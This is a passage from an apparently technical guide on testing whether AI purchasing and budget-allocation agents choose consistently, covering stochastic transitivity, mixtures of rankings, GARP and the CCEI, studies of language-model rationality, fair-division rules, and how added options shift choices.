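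An evaluator who reports an average effect should therefore use menus that resemble the company's real orders. The conditional logit can predict choices from menus with other price gaps, but the accuracy of those predictions depends on its assumptions. With enough data, the evaluator can test these assumptions by fitting the logit to the menus with small price gaps and checking whether it predicts the average effect in the menus with large ones.

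## Testing whether choices form a consistent ranking

A fitted logit gives each vendor's name one score, so it always produces a ranking, even when the agent's choices do not form one. Suppose the evaluator of the box-buying agent adds a third vendor, Cedar, and compares the vendors two at a time, with identical offers and balanced order. The agent picks Alder over Birch in 67 of 100 choices, Birch over Cedar in 67, and Cedar over Alder in 67. These choices form a cycle in which every vendor wins one comparison and loses another by the same margin, so the best-fitting logit gives all three names the same score. It predicts an even split in every pair and estimates that each name is worth zero dollars. An evaluator who relied on those figures would report that the agent ignores vendors' names, even though the names alone produce a two-to-one split in every pair.

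A cycle exposes the company to the money pump, and it also means that the agent has no favourite vendor in any general sense, because its choice depends on which two vendors happen to bid. The evaluator therefore needs to test for cycles before reporting a score or a price for any name. (For agents that divide a budget, GARP does a similar job.)

### Counting cycles

The simplest test records which vendor won the majority of choices in each pair, then looks at every set of three vendors. Three pairs can come out in eight ways, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. With *n* vendors there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. If vendor *i* beats $w_i$ of the others, the number of triples that form a cycle is

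$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

The sum counts the triples in which one vendor beats both of the others, which happens in every ranked triple and never in a cycle. Suppose a fourth vendor, Elm, joins the test, which makes four triples. If Alder and Birch each beat two vendors, each adds one to the sum. If Cedar and Elm each beat only one, they add nothing. The sum is then 2, so the other 4 − 2 = 2 triples are cycles.

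An agent that chose by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples on average. An agent with a real but weak ranking produces almost as many. If it picks Alder over Birch 55 percent of the time, Birch over Cedar 55 percent and Alder over Cedar 60 percent, one answer per pair gives a cycle 24 percent of the time. Taking the majority of 25 answers per pair lowers that only to 15 percent. If the three probabilities were 88, 88 and 98 percent, single answers would form a cycle 3 percent of the time.

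A few cycles among near-ties are therefore no reason to abandon the ranking. The evaluator can fit a logit, simulate many sets of answers from it, and check whether the agent produced more cycles than the simulations. The evaluator can also check which way the cycles run. With one independent answer per pair, the logit makes both directions equally likely in any triple. If most cycles run the same way, noise around a single set of scores is a poor explanation, even if the total number of cycles is in line with the simulations.

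### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Counting majorities ignores how large each majority is. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that the agent picks A over B, and suppose that $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half. Stochastic transitivity restates transitivity for probabilities and has three levels of strictness. The last column gives the lowest $p_{AC}$ that each level allows when $p_{AB}$ is 70 percent and $p_{BC}$ is 60 percent.

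| Grade | Requirement | Lowest $p_{AC}$ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | $p_{AC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$ | 50% |
| Moderate | $p_{AC} \ge \min(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$ | 60% |
| Strong | $p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$ | 70% |

Weak transitivity requires only that the majority choices form a ranking, possibly with ties. Strong transitivity follows if each option has a fixed place on a single scale and the choice probability depends only on those places. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that when B lies between A and C on the scale, the distance from A to C is at least as large as the distance from A to B or from B to C.

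An agent can violate strong transitivity and still have a clear ranking. Suppose Alder and Birch make the same offer except that Alder's is $1 cheaper, while Cedar's is more expensive but faster. The agent might pick Alder over Birch 99 percent of the time, because only the price separates them. A dollar matters little when comparing either offer with Cedar's, so the agent might pick Birch over Cedar 55 percent of the time and Alder over Cedar 56 percent. The ranking is Alder, Birch, Cedar, but strong transitivity would require the agent to pick Alder over Cedar at least 99 percent of the time. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), most models of random choice do not satisfy strong transitivity, and numerous experiments have refuted it.

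The triangle inequality asks instead whether the choices could come from a mixture of rankings. It requires

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1$$

for the three options in every order. To see why, suppose that the agent follows some ranking in every run, though not always the same one. It ranks A over B in a share $p_{AB}$ of runs and B over C in a share $p_{BC}$, so both must hold in at least $p_{AB} + p_{BC} - 1$ of runs. In all of those runs it also ranks A over C. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, note that with up to five options the converse holds as well, so any choice probabilities that satisfy the inequality fit some mixture of rankings.

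Neither weak transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 for $p_{AB}$, $p_{BC}$ and $p_{AC}$ satisfy weak transitivity but break the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2, which is greater than 1.

### Three consistent rankings that produce a cycle

The reverse case is more surprising. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar now make different offers, and the agent focuses on price in a third of its runs, on speed in another third and on the damage rate in the rest. Each criterion gives a complete ranking of the vendors.

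| Ranking in that run | Alder or Birch | Birch or Cedar | Cedar or Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price: Alder, Birch, Cedar | Alder | Birch | Alder |
| Speed: Birch, Cedar, Alder | Birch | Birch | Cedar |
| Damage: Cedar, Alder, Birch | Alder | Cedar | Cedar |
| Winner across runs | Alder, 2 in 3 | Birch, 2 in 3 | Cedar, 2 in 3 |

Every run is transitive, but the totals form a cycle, as in the opening example. Weak transitivity fails because the agent picks Alder over Cedar only a third of the time. The triangle inequality holds exactly at its limit of 1, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each vendor had instead won its comparison 80 percent of the time, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and no mixture of rankings could explain the choices.

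Mixtures of rankings can also hide preferences. An agent that ranks three vendors Alder, Birch, Cedar in half its runs and in the reverse order in the other half will choose each vendor half the time in every pair. Its choice rates satisfy every condition above and match those of an agent with no preference.

### Tversky's gambles

The long dispute over human cycles was largely about whether they reflect a cyclic preference or a mixture of rankings. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) reported that people produce consistent and predictable cycles under particular conditions. One of his sets contained five gambles, ranging in equal steps from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Tversky proposed that people ignore a small difference in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize, but choose the better chance once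 the difference is large enough to notice.

A purchasing agent could follow a similar rule, taking the faster offer when prices differ by less than $5 and the cheaper one otherwise. Suppose Alder offers boxes for $400 in six days, Birch for $404 in five and Cedar for $408 in four. The agent picks Birch over Alder and Cedar over Birch, but Alder over Cedar because their prices differ by $8. Randomly drawn offers may include few triples like this, so an evaluator who suspects such a rule should build them deliberately.

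Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered data from Tversky and later studies and argued that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. A person whose choices violate weak transitivity may never have held a cyclic preference, because they may have switched between rankings. Data from many studies designed to produce cycles were consistent with such switching. Others still see a systematic pattern in the violations. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals violated weak transitivity in the way their model predicted.

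Improvised measures have made the problem worse. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, re-examined an experiment in which 30 people each made 200 choices between gambles. The original researchers had used an index they invented to classify 18 people as intransitive. Brown and colleagues instead compared explicit statistical models of each person's choices. A model that allows cyclic preferences fitted best for only seven people, a transitive model fitted best for 14, and the evidence for the other nine was insufficient.

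Language models produce some of the same cycles as people. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober gave 20 open models Tversky's three sets of gambles and two later sets. They wrote each set in six formats, for 30 tests per model, and averaged the choice probabilities over both presentation orders. A model failed a test of weak transitivity if any of the set's ten triples violated it. At a temperature of 1, the models failed about a quarter of these tests, although only 330 of 6,000 triples (5.5 percent) formed a cycle. Of those cycles, 222 ran in the direction that Tversky's rule predicts.

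The models satisfied the triangle inequality more often, in roughly nine tests out of ten, but passing this test is weak evidence of a consistent ranking. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 increased the average number of passes from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober explain that a higher temperature pushes every choice towards a 50 percent split, and even splits always satisfy the inequality.

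### A test against one noisy ranking

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain models' choices. The study ran seven open models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks. In the two tasks with no right answer, the models judged which of two jokes was funnier, or which of two people a runaway car should hit, using dilemmas from the online Moral Machine experiment. In the two factual tasks, they judged which of two US cities had more people, or which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

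Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. The models received every pair in both orders and four wordings, several times each, with randomly drawn letters as labels.

To run the test, Chawla and colleagues first ordered the items by their average win rate. For each triple *i*, *j*, *k* in that order, they calculated how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity:

$$\max\left(\max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\; 0\right).$$

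They then averaged this shortfall over all the triples. Random variation produces some shortfall even if strong transitivity holds, so they needed a benchmark. They fitted a curve in which the chance of winning rises with the gap between two items' average win rates, without otherwise assuming a shape. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from that curve and compared their shortfalls with the observed one.

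The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. In one triple, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Pooling different wordings or orders could create such patterns on its own, as in the three-ranking example. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test separately within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess remained significant at the 5 percent level in all 27 combinations of model and task that they report (all except Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives). The median excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this many comparisons, even a trivial departure from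 a single ranking is statistically significant.

The control for labels is weaker. The procedure draws one pair of letters to label each pair of items and reuses them in every repetition. If a model prefers the letter K to the letter Q, that preference could distort every repetition of a comparison, and the tests with a fixed wording and order would not remove it. Chawla and colleagues did not repeat the test with fixed labels.

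### What the test rejected

The test rejected a model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise, with the same distribution for every item, before each choice. This model implies strong transitivity. The conditional logit is a model of this kind when each item has its own score, so the result is a reason for caution when summarising an agent with such scores. The benchmark is approximate because it replaces the unknown scores with average win rates, which works best when the scores are fairly close together.

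Chawla and colleagues describe this as a test of all random utility models, but they use the term for models with independent, identically distributed noise. The term usually covers more models, and *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) defines it with independent noise as a special case. An agent with one stable ranking and correlated noise, like the one that barely responded to a $1 difference, could therefore fail the test too.

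The alternative that Chawla and colleagues propose is itself a random utility model in the broad sense. For each choice, the agent draws ranking *k* with probability $\pi_k$. It then tosses a coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise chooses by a logit with that ranking's scores *θ*:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}} + e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right].$$

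Drawing a set of scores and then adding noise is the same as drawing the utilities from one combined distribution. In this mixture, items no longer have single fixed scores.

Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five rankings and calculated the effective number of rankings from their weights, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$. This is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. An asterisk marks fits in which the estimation procedure did not converge properly.

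| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |

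The mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. It is therefore a useful description of the choices, but the individual rankings should be interpreted more cautiously. In simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well and five less well, so estimates near five are doubtful. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several rankings from correlated noise.

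In eight of the 28 combinations, the choices failed the test but the fitted mixture model contained only one ranking, so something other than a mixture of rankings must explain those violations.

A model with one set of values can still produce several rankings if it is unsure of the facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th largest US city, so the model seems to have been confused about Denver's size. A purchasing agent that is unsure whether Cedar is a reliable vendor could likewise place Cedar high in some rankings and low in others.

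### Why simple investments gave better results

The twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested scored between 0.857 and 1.000 for transitivity when choosing between investments. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.968 but failed Chawla and colleagues' test on all four tasks.

Most of this contrast could come from the measure. Buchanan and Foster used only the direction of each preference, after correcting for position. When an agent preferred A to B and B to C, they checked whether it also preferred A to C, and counted how often it did. This is essentially a test of weak transitivity. Probabilities of 90, 90 and 55 percent would count as perfectly consistent on this test, while Chawla and colleagues would record a shortfall of 35 points. An agent choosing at random would score about 0.5, so 0.857 is well above chance, but it still means that the third comparison disagreed with the first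 two in one chain out of seven.

The investments were also easy to compare. Each had two numbers, and in a third of the pairs one investment was better on both. All seven open models always picked that one. Jokes and moral dilemmas can differ in many ways, which gives a model more opportunity to judge different pairs by different features.

Even on investments, a different wording lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 0.986 to 0.890. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, but Buchanan and Foster estimated its choice rates from 25 answers per menu, so some of its cycles may have arisen by chance among nearly tied options. One model they had trained to follow a single utility function still broke 5 of 120 chains, although that function explained 99 percent of the variation in its scores.

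### Showing that a ranking is consistent

Finding no significant violation is weak evidence of consistency, because a small test will rarely find one. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead starts from the hypothesis that weak transitivity fails, and rejects it only if the data are far enough from every set of probabilities that contains a cycle.

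Suppose the box-buying agent gives 100 independent answers for each pair and picks Alder over Birch 65 times and Birch over Cedar 65 times. Under Toyoda's test at the 5 percent level, it would have to pick Alder over Cedar at least 61 times before the evaluator could conclude that the three vendors form a ranking. If it picked Alder 55 times, the majorities would form a ranking, but the true probability of picking Alder over Cedar could easily be below one half, so the evaluator would need more answers. If that probability were exactly one half, no number of answers would settle the question.

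### What to do when the test fails

The evaluator should first collect more answers for the pairs involved in cycles, then repeat the test separately for each wording, order and model version. If the violations disappear within these groups, the agent has a consistent ranking in each group, and the evaluator can report how the ranking changes between groups. If violations remain, the next step depends on which consistency requirement the choices violate.

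| Result | Possible explanation | What the evaluator can report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity fails, weak holds | Some offers are easier to compare than others | The ranking, with a warning that one trade-off rate may not fit all menus |
| Weak transitivity fails, triangle inequality holds | The agent moves between rankings | Separate estimates for each kind of run, if the evaluator can tell them apart |
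| Triangle inequality fails | The agent judges different pairs by different features | Choice rates for the particular pairs that the company faces |

Seeing earlier answers can change later ones, so asking about all three pairs in one session would not reliably separate a mixture from a true cycle. When Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober showed 12 models a record of their ten most recent choices, the average number of passes for weak transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30. The evaluator can instead group separate sessions by whether the agent's reasoning starts with price or with speed.

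An agent that fails this test must still follow the rule against considering vendors' names. Swapping the names between two offers can reveal an effect of the name whether or not the agent has a consistent ranking. Such an effect breaches the brief even if the agent prefers vendor A to B, B to C, and C to A.

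## Testing how an agent divides a budget

Some agents divide money among several uses instead of choosing one option. Suppose a charity gives an agent $10,000 a month to send truckloads of food to two equally needy regions, the north and the south. Delivering a truckload to a region costs $1,000 in some months and $2,000 in others, depending on the roads. An evaluator wants to know whether the agent's spending is consistent and whether it favours one region.

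Each month, the agent passes over many divisions of the money that it could have afforded. Some of these may be divisions it chose in another month, so comparing months can reveal contradictions even though there are no pairwise choices to check for cycles.

### Finding a contradiction

We can write each purchase, or bundle, as a pair of numbers, with the truckloads for the north first. Unit costs are written in the same order, in thousands of dollars. At unit costs of (1, 2), the agent buys (2, 4), which uses the whole budget, since 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. At unit costs of (2, 1), it buys (4, 2), which also costs 10.

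When the costs were (1, 2), the agent could have bought (4, 2) for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on two more truckloads for the north. If more food is always better, the agent must rank (2, 4) strictly above (4, 2). But when the costs were (2, 1), it could have bought (2, 4) for 8, so it must also rank (4, 2) strictly above (2, 4), which means no stable ranking fits both purchases.

A purchase directly reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over any other that would have cost no more, and the preference is strict if the other would have cost less. Purchases can also reveal a preference indirectly. If one round reveals a preference for A over B and another reveals a preference for B over C, together they reveal a preference for A over C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if purchases reveal a preference for A over B, directly or indirectly, no purchase directly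 reveals a strict preference for B over A.

With three regions, the purchases can violate GARP even though no two of them conflict. In this example the budget is 12:

| Round | Unit costs | Bundle bought | Cost of round 1's bundle | Cost of round 2's bundle | Cost of round 3's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 0, 3) | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| 2 | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 3, 0) | 15 | 12 | 9 |
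| 3 | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 3) | 9 | 15 | 12 |

The agent prefers round 1's bundle to round 2's, round 2's to round 3's, and round 3's to round 1's. With only two regions, any such loop would include a direct contradiction between two rounds.

Afriat's theorem states that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them all, so that each bundle had the highest utility the agent could afford. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using theorems of this kind to evaluate AI systems, and gives the inequalities that make this one easy to check. Each round *t* needs a utility $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of rounds,

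$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\,(p_t \cdot x_s - p_t \cdot x_t),$$

where $p_t \cdot x_s$ is the cost of round *s*'s bundle at round *t*'s unit costs. In the two-region example, the inequalities are $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$s are positive.

### The size of a violation

Long records of purchases almost always violate GARP, so evaluators also need to know how serious the violations are. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). Suppose we treat a purchased bundle as preferred only to bundles that would have cost at most a fraction *e* of the money spent. The CCEI is the largest *e*, up to 1, at which the violations disappear.

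In the two-region example, the bundle the agent passed over would have cost 8 out of a budget of 10 each time. At *e* = 0.9 the limit is 9, so both strict preferences remain. At *e* = 0.8 the limit is exactly 8, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. Economists usually take this to mean that the agent wastes up to 20 percent of its budget, judged by its own ranking. The three-region example has a CCEI of 9/12, or 0.75.

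That reading assumes the ranking stayed the same. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) points out that the same violation could come from someone who spent well each time but whose preferences changed in between. This may well be the better explanation for an agent that considers cost in one session and need in the next.

The CCEI can also miss a violation when two bundles cost exactly the same. Suppose the agent buys (3, 7) at unit costs of (1, 1) and (5, 5) at unit costs of (1.5, 0.5), spending 10 each time. The bundle (5, 5) would also have cost 10 in the first round, and (3, 7) would have cost only 8 in the second, so the two choices violate GARP. But any *e* below 1 removes the exact tie, so the CCEI is still 1. Andrews proves that this problem has zero probability if the evaluator draws the costs at random from a continuous range, the agent spends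 its whole budget, and each decision depends only on that round's costs and budget. The last condition is a good reason to run every round in a new session.

### A consistent agent can still favour one region

Now suppose a different agent always gives 80 percent of the money to the north. It buys (8, 1) at unit costs of (1, 2) and (4, 2) at unit costs of (2, 1). These purchases don't conflict, because (8, 1) would have cost 17 in the second round. In fact, this agent will never violate GARP, because it spends exactly as if it were maximizing

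$$U = n^{0.8}\,s^{0.2},$$

where *n* and *s* are the truckloads sent north and south. The best way to maximize this function, known as a Cobb–Douglas utility, is to spend 80 percent on the north whatever the costs. The agent's CCEI is always 1, so a perfect score is no evidence of neutrality. An agent that sent everything north would also pass.

The evaluator can find the leaning by looking at how the agent divides the money. Each pair of unit costs should appear in both directions, so that each region is the cheaper one equally often. If the agent treats the regions alike, reversing the costs will reverse its split, and the north will receive 50 percent on average. The table compares four agents:

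| Agent's behaviour | North's share at costs (1, 2) | North's share at costs (2, 1) | Average | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys (2, 4), then (4, 2) | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Always gives the north 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Gives everything to the cheaper region | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| Sends each region the same number of truckloads | 33% | 67% | 50% | 1 |

Only one agent fails the consistency test, and it is not the one agent that has a regional leaning. The evaluator should alternate which region the prompt lists first.

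With more varied costs, the evaluator can fit a share model. A common choice is the utility function

$$U = \left[\alpha\,n^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,s^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},$$

where *α* is the weight on the north and *ρ* describes how readily the agent moves money to the cheaper region. For *ρ* below 1, maximizing this function gives

$$\ln\frac{\text{spending on north}}{\text{spending on south}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\ln\frac{\text{north's unit cost}}{\text{south's unit cost}}.$$

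This is a straight line. Its intercept measures the agent's leaning when costs are equal, and its slope measures the agent's response to cost. For the agent that always gives the north 80 percent, the slope is zero and the intercept is ln(80/20), or 1.39, which corresponds to an *α* of 0.8.

### How often random spending would pass

A high CCEI means little if an agent could easily achieve it by chance. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking this by simulating many spenders that divide each budget at random. The proportion of these spenders that violate GARP is the power of the test.

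We can calculate the power exactly for the two rounds with costs of (1, 2) and (2, 1). A random spender violates GARP only if it gives the north less than a third of the money when the north is cheaper and more than two thirds when the north is more expensive. Each has a probability of 1/3, so only one random spender in nine fails. Random spenders have an average CCEI of 0.98, so an agent's score of 0.98 would not be evidence that its choices are consistent.

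More rounds make the test harder to pass by chance. With five rounds at each pair of costs, the proportion of random spenders that fail is

$$\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5\right)^2 \approx 75\%,$$

and with twelve rounds at each it is 98 percent. The costs also have to change relative to each other. If both costs double while the budget stays the same, no contradiction between the two rounds is possible, because the agent can no longer afford anything it might have bought before.

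Studies of people show how much scores depend on the test. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) used data from an earlier experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three assets. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the mean CCEI was 0.87. Crawford and Pless analysed the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households and found a mean CCEI of 0.51, while two earlier studies of grocery data had found 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless attribute most of the gap to the number of observations, since they had about 129 shopping days per household and the earlier studies had 24 or 26 monthly totals. An agent's CCEI is therefore best compared with the scores of random spenders, or of people, on the same budgets.

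### How consistent language models have been

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to give a GPT model this kind of test. GPT-3.5 Turbo divided 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to itself and to another person, or meat and tomatoes. Over 100 repetitions of each version, the model's mean CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people doing the same tasks. The test had high power, since 99.9 percent of simulated random spenders violated GARP.

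The CCEI also reveals little about leanings in the version with payments to another person. People averaged 0.967 and the model 0.997, so both were quite consistent. But the utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to the choices imply that, at equal costs, people would keep about 82 percent of the money and the model about 52 percent.

GPT-3.5's consistency depended heavily on the format of the task. The mean CCEI fell to between 0.70 and 0.90 when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, even though the budgets were the same. It fell to between 0.78 and 0.91 when the model had to pick from 11 listed divisions.

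Larger models have since shown less of this fragility. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the versions with risky assets and with payments to another person. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994 in both, and listing the possible divisions made no significant difference. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 but were less consistent when they had to pick from a list. Their averages fell to between 0.74 and 0.89 when all 25 rounds came in a single prompt.

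In the main experiment, however, each model could see its earlier answers, which may have helped it stay consistent. An agent that starts a new session each month would not have that help.

The evidence on role prompts is mixed. In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) reported an average CCEI of only 0.13 when OpenAI's o1-mini acted as a biotechnology expert and 0.30 when it acted as an economist, compared with 0.85 and 0.92 for two agents without a specialist role. These results deserve caution because Wen also gives GPT's average in the study by Chen and colleagues as 0.873, well below the figures Chen and colleagues report for their main experiment.

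The study by Wang, Yao and colleagues found no significant effect on the CCEI when it assigned models a gender, age, education level, ethnicity or occupation. But the same roles significantly changed 36 percent of the models' decisions in a separate set of games, such as how much money to give another player. A role prompt can apparently change what an agent favours without making it less consistent, so an evaluator who monitored only the CCEI would miss the change.

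In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) applied the method to moral questions. Thirty-nine models rated their agreement with five statements, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 rounds, a model picked one of 100 combinations of ratings. Every combination used up the same budget, so agreeing more with one statement could mean agreeing less with another. The share of the budget that each point of agreement used changed between rounds.

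The 100 combinations sometimes left out the one a consistent model would have picked, so some violations were unavoidable. Seror therefore compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated random choosers facing the same options. Seven models scored higher than at least 95 percent of the random choosers, whereas we would expect about two to do so by chance. Some models picked "Option 1" every time. These results are modest evidence of stable moral preferences in a few models from 2024, and very little evidence of them in the rest.

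### Stricter tests

GARP requires only that some increasing utility function fits the purchases. An evaluator who knows more about the form the function should take can apply a stricter test. Suppose the charity's agent has to buy supplies before it knows which of two equally likely floods will happen, and each truckload is useful in only one of them. The bundles (2, 4) and (4, 2) then each give an equal chance of 2 or 4 useful truckloads. Buying (2, 4) for 10 when (4, 2) costs 8 is therefore a mistake even in a single round, whereas a GARP violation requires at least two rounds.

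According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, economists can extend the CCEI to cover this requirement, called stochastic dominance, and expected utility, which requires the agent to weight the value of each outcome by its probability. In each case, the index measures how far the budgets would have to shrink before the choices met the requirement.

The same idea can be used to test whether an agent is neutral. If the two regions are equally in need, the charity has no reason to prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4). At unit costs of (2, 1), the agent that always gives the north 80 percent buys (4, 2) for 10, although (2, 4) would have cost 8. Its CCEI is 1 under GARP, but 0.8 if we also require it to value the regions equally.

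Andrews discusses a test of whether an agent's investments fit a single set of beliefs about what will happen and a single utility function for money. The test could detect an agent that has consistent beliefs and consistent preferences but fails to combine them properly. Andrews found no study that had applied it to language models.

Such tests have the advantage that people don't need to supply correct answers. Afriat's theorem works in both directions, so if an agent's purchases satisfy GARP, no further analysis of those purchases could show that the agent is inconsistent in this sense. But Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent agent may still pursue a terrible objective.

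### Which divisions models consider fair

A charity that treats the regions alike can still divide the money in several ways. If a truckload costs 1 in the north and 2 in the south, equal spending would send 5 truckloads north and 2.5 south, while equal deliveries would send about 3.3 to each. If the charity doesn't say which it wants, the agent has to apply its own idea of fairness.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested which formal rules of fair division match models' judgements. In each scenario, four people shared ten items that they could not split, such as a pirate crew's treasure. The model played one of the four and judged the share it received. The researchers compared its answers with those of 150 people who saw the same scenarios.

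The two strictest rules in the study were envy-freeness and proportionality. A division is envy-free if nobody values another person's share more than their own. It is proportional if each of the four people receives at least a quarter of the total value, as they see it. Such divisions don't always exist when people can't split the items, so the study also included three weaker rules:

- Envy-freeness up to one good allows envy if removing one item from the other person's share would end it.
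- Proportionality up to one good allows a share that would reach a quarter of the value with one more item.
- The maximin share rule guarantees each person as much as they could secure by dividing the items into four bundles and receiving the worst one.

When the models could see everyone's share, they judged envy-free divisions fair most often, followed by proportional ones. They were least likely to accept divisions that met only one of the three weaker rules, with no significant difference among those rules. People ranked the rules in the same order but were more lenient. They accepted divisions that met only a weaker rule about half the time, while the most advanced reasoning models almost never did.

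The models' reasoning also depended on the question. Han and colleagues used another model to classify three models' written reasoning. When the models were shown only their own share and asked whether it was acceptable, their reasoning was mostly about whether the share was proportional. When they were shown every share and asked whether to swap, their reasoning was mostly about their own gain, unless the division was envy-free.

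These are judgements by a recipient about a finished division, so they may not predict how a model divides a charity's money. In FairFund-Bench, that division depended heavily on whether the claimants' stories differed. The evaluator should ask the charity whether it wants equal spending, equal deliveries or the most food for the money, and then test the agent with that instruction in its prompt.

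## Testing whether the other options change the choice

Most of the tests for the box-buying agent compared two offers, but a company that asks for bids may receive three one week and eight the next. A preference measured with one set of offers may not hold with another. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, GPT-5 favoured the product it saw first by 17 percentage points when choosing between two. In a smaller run with three products, this effect reversed, and GPT-5 avoided the first product by 31 points. Its preference for the highest-rated product grew from 62 to 91 points. The smaller run covered only 20 sets of products, so the sizes of its effects are rough.

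The conditional logit assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that adding an offer from Cedar does not change the odds between Alder and Birch. If IIA holds, the evaluator can measure the value of Alder's name on pairs and apply it to menus of any size. Otherwise, the value applies only to menus like the ones in the test.

### Three ways a third offer can matter

Suppose Alder offers boxes for $400 in six days, Birch offers them for $410 in four, and the agent picks each half the time. Cedar then joins the menu. Research on people has identified three common effects, which depend on what Cedar offers:

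| Effect | Cedar's offer | How it compares | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | $411 in four days, with slightly less damage | Almost the same as Birch's | Birch loses more orders than Alder |
| Attraction | $414 in five days | Worse than Birch's on both counts, but faster than Alder's | Birch gains on Alder |
| Compromise | $420 in two days | Makes Birch's the middle offer | Birch gains on Alder |

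*Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) credits the similarity effect to Tversky (1972), the attraction effect to Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), and the compromise effect to Simonson (1989). Researchers call the inferior offer in the attraction effect a decoy.

All three effects violate IIA. The attraction effect can also raise Birch's share above the 50 percent it had before Cedar was added, which no random utility model allows. In such a model, the agent chooses Birch from the three options only when Birch has a higher utility than both Alder and Cedar, and in all those cases it would also have chosen Birch over Alder alone. Adding an option therefore can't raise an existing option's share, a requirement called regularity.

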